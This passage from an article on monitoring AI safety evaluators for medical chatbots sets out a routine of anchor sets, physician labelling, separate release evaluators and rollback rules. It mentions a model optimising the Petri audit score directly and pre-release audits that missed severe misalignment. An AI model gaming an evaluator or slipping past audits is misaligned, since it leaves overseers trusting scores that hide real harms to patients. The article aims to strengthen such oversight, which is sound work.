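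The final test, a set of Petri audits, was separate from the search, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits, so it could share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by optimising the Petri score itself. The resulting model scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but this score is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models because Petri was the target.

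Separation also can't help when every grader makes the same mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on tasks that are hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues limited their study to problems with existing benchmarks partly for this reason. Medical safety is only partly easy to supervise, since a specialist can recognise a late referral, but a harm that the rubric doesn't mention may go unnoticed.

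### An operating routine

A developer can turn these tests into a routine:

1. **Version everything.** Store each verdict with the exact versions of the evaluator's model, rubric, few-shot examples, threshold and chatbot. Record which examples the software retrieved, because they can differ from one reply to the next. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly call for "version-locked" evaluation.
2. **Keep an anchor set.** Have physicians label a fixed set of replies, for example 100 unsafe and 200 safe, covering every category of harm. Run the evaluator on it every week and before every change, and never use it for tuning.
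3. **Label a fresh sample every month.** Include replies that the evaluator passed, and add a few from the anchor set without their old labels to see whether the physicians' criteria have changed.
4. **Use a separate evaluator for release decisions.** It should come from another model family and play no part in training or in choosing between checkpoints. Physicians should also label a sample of the candidate's replies.
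5. **Set the conditions for relabelling and rollback in advance.** Someone who has just spent a month on a new version will find it hard to set them fairly afterwards.

The anchor set and the fresh sample serve different purposes. The anchor set shows whether the evaluator has changed, but it contains only kinds of failure that were already known. After cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it had missed. A developer should likewise add newly discovered failures to the tests, but in a separate set, so that new anchor scores remain comparable with old ones.

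User ratings counted both in training OpenAI's GPT-4o update and in approving it, which shows why the release decision needs separate evidence. Even a separate release evaluator becomes more like a training signal each time the developer changes the chatbot in response to the evaluator's verdicts, so after enough rounds the developer needs a new one.

Relabelling is due when physicians change more of their old labels than they did in an earlier repeat test, when the rubric changes, or when the chatbot gains a new user group or function. It is also due when the evaluator's miss rate on the fresh sample exceeds the agreed limit while its anchor results stay the same. In that case, the new replies probably differ from the stored ones, and restoring an old evaluator wouldn't help.

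The developer should roll back the evaluator to the last version that passed if a new version misses emergencies that the old one caught, or if its verdicts on the anchor set change by more than chance and nobody can explain why. If the chatbot improves according to the evaluator used in training but not according to the physicians or the release evaluator, the developer should return it to the last checkpoint on which all three agreed.

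Waiting for statistical proof of harm would make these rules too weak. Suppose a new evaluator misses 11 unsafe anchor replies that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed. Fourteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time, so the difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The developer should still keep the old version, because the new one should replace it only if there is evidence that it is no worse. Chen and colleagues' check on general ability had this weakness because it rejected a method only if the decline was clearly larger than chance. Every chosen method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

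Eventually the anchor set needs replacing, because medical guidelines change and developers get to know its cases. The same evaluator should grade both the old and new sets before the old one is retired. If its miss rate is 10% on the old set and 15% on the new one, the next report can attribute the 5-point difference to the change of test.
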